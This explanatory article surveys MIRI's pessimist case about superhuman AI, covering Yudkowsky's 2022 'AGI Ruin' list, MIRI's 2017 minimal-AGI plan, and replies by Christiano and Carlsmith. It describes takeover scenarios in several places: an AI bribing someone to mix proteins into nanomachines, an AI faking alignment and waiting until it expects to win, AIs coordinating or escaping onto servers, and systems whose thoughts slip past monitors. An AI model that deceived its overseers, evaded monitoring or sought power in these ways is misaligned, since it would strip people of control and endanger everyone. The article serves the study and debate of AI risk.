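# Pessimist lists of conditions humanity must meet to survive superhuman AI

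## What the lists are and who wrote them

Since 2017, a small group of writers at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published plans, lists and a book describing what humanity would have to get right to survive AI that is smarter than people. They do not expect humanity to succeed on its present course. In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's position, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. The requirements behind that figure are best considered separately, because a reader can accept one and reject another.

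Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI took its present name in 2013. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is a self-taught researcher who left school in the eighth grade. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where he and his colleagues publish much of their work. Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI in 2014. He ran the institute from 2015 and became its president in 2023, when Malo Bourgon took over as chief executive. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, Soares is the primary author of most of its agenda on "agent foundations", the theory of how an idealized reasoner should think and decide.

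Both men worked on the technical problem for years before they turned to public warnings. In 2020 Soares judged that the research directions MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020), and in 2023 the institute moved its main effort to warning policymakers and the public. That failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, though a poor approach would also explain it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. MIRI defines superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Yudkowsky often writes "AGI" when he means a system well past human ability, so the two terms are not always distinct in his older texts.

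Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, including when it could do otherwise, which is the hardest part. MIRI points out that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. It can also act docile for as long as that is convenient. So if an AI behaves well when it has no real alternative, its makers learn little about what it would do if it had one.

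The main texts ask for different things. MIRI's 2017 strategy, published with its year-end fundraiser, called for a careful project to build the least capable aligned AGI that could still end the period of danger. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", from June 2022, asks for an AI that is aligned the first time a failure would be fatal and powerful enough to keep everyone else from building a lethal one. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from September 2025, asks for a worldwide halt.

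Little, Brown published the book on September 16, 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. Its central claim is that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", human extinction will very likely result. The title omits the condition about techniques, but the argument depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold that every possible superintelligence would be deadly. Reviewers were divided. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found the book compelling and its claims credible, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that matters were worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

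*The Problem* covers much of the same material more briefly. MIRI put it on its website in February 2025. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), a group of six that includes Yudkowsky and Soares, reposted it on LessWrong that August. It is useful here mainly because it spells out basic steps that Yudkowsky's list compresses or skips.

### The 2022 list

Yudkowsky says he tried several times to write an orderly explanation of why AGI would be lethal, and failed. People have different reasons for hope, and each wants a different point answered first, so he instead published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". It has 43 numbered items, each arguing against some belief that humanity would survive AGI on anything like the present path.

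This makes it a list of obstacles, and the conditions for survival are their opposites. For example, Yudkowsky writes that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal, so the matching condition is to succeed on that try.

Yudkowsky's list is better organized than he suggests. Items 1 to 9 describe the strategic situation: how capable AI will become, how many attempts people get, how long they have, and what an aligned system would need to be able to do. Items 10 to 36 are technical and take up most of the text. They start with the shift from safe training conditions to dangerous real ones, then discuss how hard it is to get a chosen goal into an AI at all and how little anyone can learn by looking inside one. They then cover a few schemes that Yudkowsky considers hopeless, such as setting several AIs to watch each other. Items 37 to 43 concern the state of the field. He argues that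 safety researchers mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that nobody has a plan that holds up to even brief scrutiny. These items are also the most personal, and in them he complains that after twenty-one years he is still the one who has to write the list.

Yudkowsky assumes that his readers already accept two older ideas. Orthogonality is the thesis that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so an AI would not become kind merely by becoming smart. Instrumental convergence is the observation that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, an AI can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping that goal unchanged and gathering resources. Yudkowsky does not defend either idea in the list, so someone who rejects one of them will find much of the list irrelevant.

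He defines success carefully and sets the bar low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some huge, world-protecting task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that if anyone at all survives, the alignment problem has been solved. He does not ask for proof that an AI is safe, for an AI with exactly the right human values, or for one that settles moral dilemmas on which sensible people disagree.

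One common reply to the pessimists, that alignment need not be perfect, is therefore no objection to his view, because he agrees with it. He claims that present techniques will not deliver even this much. He adds that nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting from certain extinction to less than certain extinction, and that anyone who managed this could probably cut the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He gives no argument for this second claim. If the difficulty were spread more evenly, partial successes would be worth more than he allows, and a half-working method might meaningfully reduce the risk.

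Yudkowsky does not think that anything on the list is impossible. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to a change in how engineers build neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern AI. For decades, most networks passed their signals through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which hampered training in networks with many layers. Researchers later found that a far simpler function, max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, worked much better. They could have used it earlier, but they had not yet discovered it by trial and error.

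He thinks humanity would find the equivalent ideas for alignment if it had a century and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic about the circumstances, because people will have to use the fragile methods they have, under time pressure, on a problem where the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again. He would be wrong if there turned out to be more time, or if early failures proved survivable.

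### AI will not stop at human level

Item 1 on the list is that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within about a day, and without studying any human games, it surpassed everything people had worked out about Go. It didn't need human players to learn from, so it could keep improving after it overtook the best of them.

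Yudkowsky also argues that a smarter system could reach the right conclusion from much less evidence than people need. Each bit of information that a learner could not already predict can eliminate at most half of the probability the learner spreads over competing hypotheses. Because the halvings multiply, thirty such bits are enough, in principle, to single out one hypothesis from about a billion equally likely ones. Yudkowsky thinks that human learning falls far short of this limit.

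MIRI relies more on the physical differences between computers and brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have far more working memory. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Software is also easier to revise than a brain. An AI that helps improve AI can produce a better AI, which can then improve the next one faster. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion".

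The argument from Go is the weakest of these. The rules of Go are complete and exact, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won. Much real work offers neither advantage. MIRI itself drew a more modest lesson from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). It took the program's victories as a sign that existing techniques go further than expected in games like Go, and so as a reason to expect fewer conceptual breakthroughs before AI rivals people in other areas.

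But the premise requires only that AI not stay for long at about the level of the best human scientists, so it doesn't depend on the Go example or, strictly, on an intelligence explosion. It would be an odd coincidence if the limit for machines were just where evolution left the human brain. MIRI doubts that "human-level" describes a real stage, and expects weaker AIs to be far above people at some tasks and below them at others. The premise leaves the speed at which AI passes through the range of human ability more open than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. He concludes that, unless someone intervenes, nothing guarantees a pace at which people can comfortably react.

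### A capable enough AI could overpower humanity

In item 2, Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently capable AI with even a moderately wide channel for affecting the world would not find it hard to build up overwhelming force without relying on human infrastructure. His usual example involves biotechnology. An AI with internet access orders proteins from a commercial laboratory and bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny, crude factory, which builds better microscopic machines. These spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

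Yudkowsky presents the story as the least that such an AI could do, and expects a real one to find something better. This makes the premise hard to test, because if a critic shows that one route fails, he can reply that a better planner would take another. Events did favor him on one detail. Critics used to object that even a superintelligence would need a planet-sized computer to work out how proteins fold. He notes dryly that one hears this less since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

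MIRI argues for the same premise without relying on any particular weapon. It compares superhuman AI, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed. One week for everyone else would be almost two hundred years for them. They would win a war for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast one thinks, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster does not make the weekly shopping a hundred times quicker, but argues that good planners need fewer experiments. Designers of space probes cannot afford many test flights, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations. A very fast thinker could treat every project that way, and could favor microscopic machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker to test and multiply.

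The crux is how far thought can replace experiment. If it can't replace much, an AI that outclassed every human scientist might still need years of laboratory work, much of it visible, before it could threaten anyone. People would then have some chance to notice and respond. MIRI replies that such an AI would hide what it was doing and prepare several attempts at once, only one of which would have to work.

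On this account, an unaligned AI strong enough to act on its goals is dangerous even if it doesn't hate people. Its motive for harming them comes from instrumental convergence. Humans use land, sunlight and matter that the AI could use for something else, and they might build a rival AI with different goals. Even an AI too strong for humans to threaten could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of what it builds. MIRI compares this indifference to how little thought builders give to the crabgrass on a construction site.

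### The three requirements

If both premises hold, developers will at some point run an AI that could defeat humanity if it tried, and a bad enough mistake with it will leave nobody to learn from it. The pessimists derive three requirements from this. Alignment has to work on the first critical try, which is the first time an AI could disempower people if it wanted to, so that they have to rely on its motives. Someone has to stop every other developer from building an unaligned AI, either with the help of an aligned one or through an international halt. And the world needs institutions able to do both. The discussion below starts with MIRI's 2017 plan, which assigned all of this to a single project, and then covers alignment, the means of stopping other developers, and the institutions.

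## MIRI's 2017 plan: a minimal aligned AGI and time to use it safely

In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI asked for money to hire about ten more researchers and explained how it thought the arrival of AGI could go well. It reasoned backward from the outcome it wanted, asking how that outcome would most likely come about, then asking the same about each answer until it reached something people could work on immediately.

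Calling the chain a "plan" is slightly misleading. At least two readers took it for MIRI's own program, and MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. The chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had turned out well. MIRI was not trying to build AGI itself but hoped to make the job easier for whoever did.

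### From a good future back to one careful project

The chain starts from a long-run future that is good for all sentient beings. MIRI declined to describe this future because people know too little about it, and anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore first needs a stable period in which decision-makers could improve their judgment and researchers could solve the full problem of aligning AIs that act entirely on their own.

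MIRI uses the term "acute risk period" for the years in which some developer could build an AI that destroys humanity. A stable period can't begin until those years are over. MIRI wanted the acute risk period to end before anyone made irreversible choices about the long term, because it expected choices made against a deadline to go very badly.

MIRI thought people would need some new technology to end the period. It believed several plausible technologies would work, though it named none. It expected AGI to arrive before any of them, so the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have AGI systems do the science and engineering. The systems would need to do only a fairly small set of concrete tasks, provided the result kept anyone else from building a destructive AI. MIRI's writers call an action with that result a pivotal act.

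The AGI that does this work has to be aligned, and MIRI wanted it to be minimal, with only the capabilities the work requires. Its builder has to be what MIRI calls an operationally adequate project, with the secrecy, caution, command and resources to handle a dangerous AI safely. The builder also needs a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety.

MIRI set a high standard for how well the builders must understand their system. They should be able to give a reasonable account of what all of its advanced computation is for. They should be able to state every basic assumption behind their argument that the system is safe, and check each one. They should refuse any modification that would make them lose this understanding. MIRI compared this to well-designed secure software, where a specialist can explain fairly simply why there are no unforeseen holes.

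Most AI designs would not allow such an account. MIRI expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after the fact would require delays of several years, so leading researchers would have to steer toward more understandable designs well in advance. MIRI focused its own work on this, studying gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making, and planned to share what it learned with the leading developers.

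Earlier in 2017, MIRI had come to think it moderately more likely than before that AGI would arrive by 2035. If it did, few new developers would have time to enter the field, and existing ones, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, would matter more. MIRI also decided to keep its newest research private for at least most of that year, partly to avoid helping others reach AGI sooner.

MIRI said that no project met all of the conditions in 2017. It also acknowledged other, less likely routes to a good outcome, and thought the world should put some effort into them. The most disputable step in its argument is from the need to end the danger to the need to build an AGI. If governments could end the acute risk period by agreement, humanity would not need an aligned AGI, or a project fit to build one, until much later.

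### Why the AGI should be minimal

Much of the argument for a limited system comes from Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed many entries on alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows people's orders and can complete each one with limited effort and resources. If someone asks a well-made task AI to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. The entry contrasts this kind of AI with a "sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals.

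A task AI needs less power than a sovereign, which would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Developers could in principle limit a task AI to the power its task demands. A task AI also needs to know less about human values. Describing "cure cancer" to a machine in a way that rules out killing the patients is hard, but it may be much easier than describing everything people care about. A task AI can also ask its users questions as it works, if it recognizes that an order is ambiguous.

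Arbital describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback it mentions is that people who control an obedient and extremely capable machine face a temptation to misuse it every time they give an order, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while building it.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, applied the same thinking to the choice of task. He argued that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He measured a plan's danger by the kind of thinking it requires from the AI, not by how risky its physical steps appear, so a plan to build alarming new machines could be safer than one that required the AI to model human minds in detail. He also considered it dangerous for the AI to search for strategies across every field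 of knowledge, and wanted it to do so rarely, in view of its programmers, and only with their permission.

Bensinger's general reason is that each capability developers have to align adds difficulty and more points at which they can fail. If they had an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, they would get all of them right about 60% of the time with ten capabilities and about 36% of the time with twenty. Real failures would often share a cause, so the numbers are only an illustration, but having fewer capabilities to align would still be safer.

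Some readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was recommending a bare minimum of safety work on a weak system. Bensinger replied that developers should both limit the system and overengineer it for safety. A good design should fail safely even if the AI turns out much smarter than its makers intended. Someone then asked whether a project could leave a known problem unsolved and run its AI below the level at which the problem would appear. The reply was that a project that had to rely heavily on this would probably be in a very bad state. Unlike a safe AI, its AI would still look for harmful solutions and would fail to find them only because it lacked the hardware.

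The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that narrow tasks make the problem much easier. In an exchange beneath the Arbital entry, he compared a task AI with one that predicts what instructions a person would give and follows them. The task AI has to wait for a human at every medium-term or long-term decision, which he thought would soon become impractical and put its owners at a great disadvantage. He also doubted that an AI could follow an order such as "do no harm" unless it could already predict quite well what people would regard as harm.

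Yudkowsky answered that a cautious AI might be able to make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It could keep its side effects small and report the large ones for people to check. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that a sovereign would be much harder to build. But he also gave some weight to the possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case choosing a narrow task would make the problem almost no easier. Neither man had a system to test his view on. If Christiano was right about the disadvantage, the builders of a minimal AGI would lose time as well as power, and they would need a longer lead.

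### How a project uses up its lead

Lead time is how far a careful project is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it can spend on safety. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that alignment predictably requires extra code and testing, and rules out some of the fastest methods. He expected a careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner, even if both had the same ideas and computing power. He argued mostly by analogy, for example with space probes, which take engineers much longer because they can't be fixed after launch.

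Suppose that a careful project has a working but unsafe AGI in January 2030, that its nearest rival is 12 months behind, and that the remaining safety work takes 24 months. The rival reaches the same point in January 2031, a year before the careful project is ready, and can run its own system without doing the safety work. The careful project can try to make its rivals wait, cut its safety work in half, or carry on and lose the lead. If using the safe AI to end the acute risk period takes another six months, the project's lead is 18 months too short.

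Safety work done before the last stretch doesn't use up the lead, which is one reason MIRI wanted developers to choose understandable designs years earlier. Secrecy also matters, because a rival who steals the system or the main ideas behind it can erase a 12-month lead in a day.

In July 2017 Soares wrote a list of ways safety problems could use up an AI team's lead time, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company that has built a capable general learner with methods like today's. The system is not yet dangerous, but a reckless company could have it improving itself within a year. Soares then asked what the company might discover that would force it to stop and rebuild large parts of the system.

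For example, the programmers may want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but its internal "language" is unreadable or changes faster than their tools can follow. They may forbid it to think about deceiving people, and find that it can no longer ask them useful questions, because both abilities depended on the same understanding of what people believe. They may want it to design a machine for which they have no training examples, when training by example is the only way they know to give it a goal. Or they may find that outsiders can easily trick or blackmail the system, and need many months to harden it. In each case they have noticed the problem and need the time to fix its cause. Soares warned that a team that removed only the symptoms would eventually silence its alarms without making the AI safe.

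Because the list consists of imagined cases, it can show how delays could arise, but not how long they would be or how many a real project would meet. Soares later called it narrow. According to context added when the list came out, a careful group should aim to reach AGI with more than a year of lead, including ideas it has accumulated and not published. Soares also came to think that the list made the situation look too easy. He expected that a team might briefly glimpse its system's thoughts, see that the system was trying to kill everyone, and have no idea how to change that. Extra months would not help a team that didn't know how to use them.

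### The size of the lead in late 2026

No AI company has a visible lead of a year. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that about a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Other rankings differ on which model is ahead. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places it first on 206 professional tasks.

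Google is close behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. A careful project at any one of these companies would have at least two strong rivals.

It would also have to consider open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The gap between the best private models and the best open-weight ones therefore indicates how long only a few organizations have a new capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by counting the days an open-weight model took to match a score a private model had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days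 behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the capabilities index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026. Mantell and Stewart estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, which would make the longer estimate more reliable. But even ten months is less than the lead MIRI's circle wanted a careful project to have over its closest competitor. The closest competitors are the other large companies, which are much less far behind than open models.

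These figures cover only released products, and a release date shows only when a company chose to make a model public. One company could have been using a much stronger system internally for months, or could have an unpublished idea that its rivals will take a year to find. The plan also depends on the size of the lead when somebody first builds an AGI able to end the acute risk period. A lead of weeks could grow by then if AI speeds up research at one company more than at the others. The public evidence shows no sign of the lead that the 2017 plan required, but it can't rule out a hidden one.

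The companies also have commercial reasons not to keep the system minimal. Kan and colleagues chose their tasks from the fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, finance, cybersecurity and AI research. A company that wants to sell to all these markets has good reason to give one model all the abilities they require, whereas a minimal AGI would have only the abilities its task needed.

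### Why MIRI gave the plan up

MIRI first lost hope in its own part of the work. Since 2017 it had been looking for a practical way to build AI without gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. If MIRI had succeeded, developers might have had the understandable design that the plan required. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares explained that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

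The setback did not raise MIRI's opinion of other people's proposals, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says it began cutting alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. One employee, giving a personal view during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

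MIRI held on to the broader hope for longer. In a strategy update by Bourgon that January, MIRI (2024) acknowledged that until recently it had expected more from some use of aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than from an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. It changed its mind during 2023 for two reasons. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. The public and policymakers had also responded better to warnings about extinction than it had predicted. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* in March 2023 was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and that autumn the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking Bourgon and the other guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

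MIRI gave up the plan because it no longer expected anyone to align an AGI soon enough, and a longer lead would have helped only if it gave developers enough time to do so. It still believed that the acute risk period has to end before humanity can settle its long-term future. But it now hoped that governments would halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. MIRI thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

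In a note to the same update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years. She thought MIRI was better suited to research, and wanted more technical work that would persuade government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies.

Another objection came from a reader of the update, who said that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Their failure would be weak evidence that the problem can't be solved in time. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades searching for the ether, the medium in which they thought light traveled, before Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary. Even if a similar advance is possible in alignment,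 the 2017 plan needed it to come before a careless developer built AGI.

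## Alignment that works on the first critical try

In item 3 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger from AI to the first critical try, because people can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. He adds that nobody can tell them beforehand which details they must get right.

He gives several examples of an AI strong enough to make a try critical. One can design microscopic machines, and its owners have told it to build them. Another has no such permission but can get onto the internet and pay someone to mix the ingredients. Another can break into enough computers to build an AI smarter than itself. He also includes any AI that can control people like machinery and exchange messages with them, and any AI that could improve itself until it could do one of these things. So a project can reach the critical try unintentionally if it runs a system with more ability or access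 than its staff believe.

### What has to carry over

In items 10 to 15, Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't expect safe practice to be enough. In item 10, he argues that developers can't train an AI by scoring its outputs if the outputs kill the scorers. They have to train and test the AI while it is too weak to do great harm, then rely on it when it is strong enough to kill everyone. When a system faces situations unlike those in its training, machine learning researchers call the change a distribution shift. Yudkowsky claims that alignment has to survive a very large shift, and that developers can't see how the AI behaves after the shift until they already depend on it.

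They could avoid the shift by giving the AI only work that it has already practiced safely. He answers in item 11 that such an AI would be too weak to help. He wants one that can perform a pivotal act, and nobody can afford a million failed attempts at building microscopic machines to teach an AI how. A project that tried to destroy the world's AI chips wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts either, because people would notice. The AI's skills and good behavior therefore both have to extend far beyond what it has practiced. Someone who sees no need for a pivotal act can reject this step, but would then need another way to stop less careful developers.

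According to item 12, higher intelligence is itself a distributional shift. A smarter AI notices options, and may think in ways, that a weaker one did not. A problem can be absent at the lower level of intelligence, or disappear after a repair and come back later.

In item 13, Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many alignment problems developers will see in time. One problem he expects is that a superintelligence will change its outward behavior to look more aligned than it is. He has no idea how early this will appear compared with the other problems, so he guesses the middle. If a superintelligence has twenty alignment problems, about ten would then first appear after AIs have begun to deceive people. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work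 on the real versions. The figure of one half is not based on evidence, and if deception appears late, developers will see most of the other problems first.

Some alignment problems may have no safe version to practice on. Yudkowsky's example in item 14 is an AI that sees a real chance to kill its programmers and take over. A weaker AI that considered this would correctly conclude that it would fail, so it never faces the same choice. Developers can stage an imitation and train the AI to behave well in it, but he expects this to produce only narrow fixes that would fail in a system that thinks very different thoughts. The staff would also be facing the situation for the first time, with habits they had formed around systems that couldn't hurt them.

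In item 15 he adds that several safeguards could fail together if capability rises quickly, and he cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and they kept doing so after they invented farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Then technology advanced rapidly, bringing contraception among other things, and many of the conditions that had tied human desires to reproduction broke at about the same time. He regards this as the only known case in which a process of blind improvement produced general intelligence. But it is only one case, and developers can sometimes notice and correct this kind of drift, which natural selection could not do. For the safeguards to fail this way, AI capability would also have to rise too fast for developers to correct the problem.

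### One critical try and many earlier ones

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to the list, Christiano writes that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers have small models of alignment failures to study, standards for understanding a network's inner workings that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from trial and error.

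Yudkowsky doesn't make the stronger claim in item 3, where he says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But in the items that follow he gives many reasons why that information might be useless when it matters, and a reader could easily conclude that he expects almost nothing from it.

Christiano also concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it before it is too late. People will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer some of the biggest questions. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. A company could have the means to learn what it needs to know and still not use them.

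His main technical objection is that no foreseeable way of building AI would require developers to align a weak system and then carry the result to a much stronger one in a single leap. They can keep training as capability gradually increases and check the system at each stage. Training also selects against an AI that hides what it can do, because developers reward impressive work. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, people will have seen earlier ones do things that are only slightly less impressive. Those earlier AIs could also speed up alignment research before any AI is catastrophically dangerous.

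He replies similarly to item 11. He expects early powerful AIs to learn small tasks with quick feedback and to combine those abilities in large projects, which will at first involve many people. No AI would have to go straight from harmless exercises to building microscopic machines on its own.

On item 13, Christiano thinks that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, but if they succeed, the AI no longer hides the remaining problems and they can study those too. So it doesn't much matter that half of the problems come after deception. This is a good answer if the solution keeps working as the AI gets smarter, but Yudkowsky doubts that it will.

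Continuous training makes each step in ability smaller, but it doesn't remove the change described in item 14. Suppose a company retrains its system every month, and its chance of overpowering humanity, if it tried, rises from 0 to 1%, then 10%, then 60%. An attempt at 1% would almost certainly fail and would teach the company a great deal, so an AI that plans well would wait. The company would see good behavior in all four months, but this wouldn't show what the AI would do once it expected to win. Christiano's point helps most if AIs misbehave before they are good at judging their chances, or if developers can find out what an AI intends without waiting for it to act.

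### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that people make critical tries all the time. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water relies on it not containing a deadly poison and couldn't learn from being wrong, but nobody worries because the water is almost certainly fine. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. A single try is frightening when failure is reasonably likely and practice can't make it much less likely. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that practice won't be similar enough to the real situation.

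He places the critical try at the point where AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could overpower humanity if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. Disaster then requires only that this one AI try. Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let any AI reach this position. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI from taking over, by spreading power widely (including power that comes from AI) and continually improving defenses. This would be much harder if one AI could copy or improve itself very fast, or started far ahead of the rest.

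A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and are able to arrange it. This is harder to avoid, because people may need some AIs to restrain others. A bank might need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, and a country might need AI-run forces against a rival's. If all the defenders joined all the AIs they were supposed to restrain, there might be nobody left to oppose them. Disaster would require every AI in the group to try to take over and to coordinate with the others.

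Carlsmith suggests two ways to prevent or delay this. People can rely less on AI agents for their defense and more on AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, ordinary technology they can check, or human labor. They can also keep the AIs from communicating privately. He thinks this might work against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but looks difficult against far smarter ones in settings people don't understand. If AI development continues unabated, he expects some group of AIs to gain a coordination advantage eventually.

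AIs could also push humanity aside without working together. Carlsmith uses the term "short-term correlation advantage" for a situation in which people would lose control if some set of AIs all sought power within a short period, each for its own ends. Unconnected AIs are very unlikely to act at the same time by chance, but a war or a natural disaster could make the same moment attractive to many of them. One AI's visible revolt could also prompt others to act, either to share in the gains or because they expected to be worse off once people had put it down. Cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent this, so a correlation advantage is harder to avoid than a coordination advantage.

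With a long-term correlation advantage, AIs can defeat humanity even if their attempts are spread over a long period. For example, one AI escapes from a company and copies itself onto servers in one country, and six months later an unrelated AI does the same somewhere else. If this situation arises, it is worse than the short-term version, because the attempts don't have to happen close together. But it is easier to prevent, because people have six months to deal with the first AI before the second one starts, and they would have to fail at this repeatedly for humanity to lose.

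All four kinds end in disaster only if AIs seek power. A misaligned AI might instead cheat on its tasks or behave erratically, which people could survive and fix. If misalignment rarely leads an AI to scheme for control, the first critical try would be much less dangerous, even if alignment often failed.

Passing one critical try doesn't end the danger either. Somebody may build a stronger AI afterward, and people won't necessarily know when a try is taking place. If the tries are independent and carry risks *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃…, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… If the tries never stop, this chance stays above zero only when the risks add up to a finite total. For example, if the first try carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving every try. If the risks are instead 1 in 100,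 1 in 101, 1 in 102 and so on, the chance falls to about 50% after a hundred tries and keeps falling toward zero. Real tries would not be independent, since an aligned AI from an early one could make later ones safer, but the risk would still have to fall quickly or the tries would have to stop.

### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an exasperated 2026 essay. He proposed the name "Irretrievability Problem" because he had found that many people in AI safety misunderstood "one shot". He denies ever saying that people should learn nothing from weaker AIs or work everything out from theory. He asks whether they will learn *enough*, and looks at three projects whose makers had learned a great deal.

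NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Nobody could go there to repair it, so the engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that even if engineers can repair a distant machine remotely, they still can't fix it when the fault is in the repair system. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, has the same weakness, because people can't use it to fix a failure of corrigibility itself.

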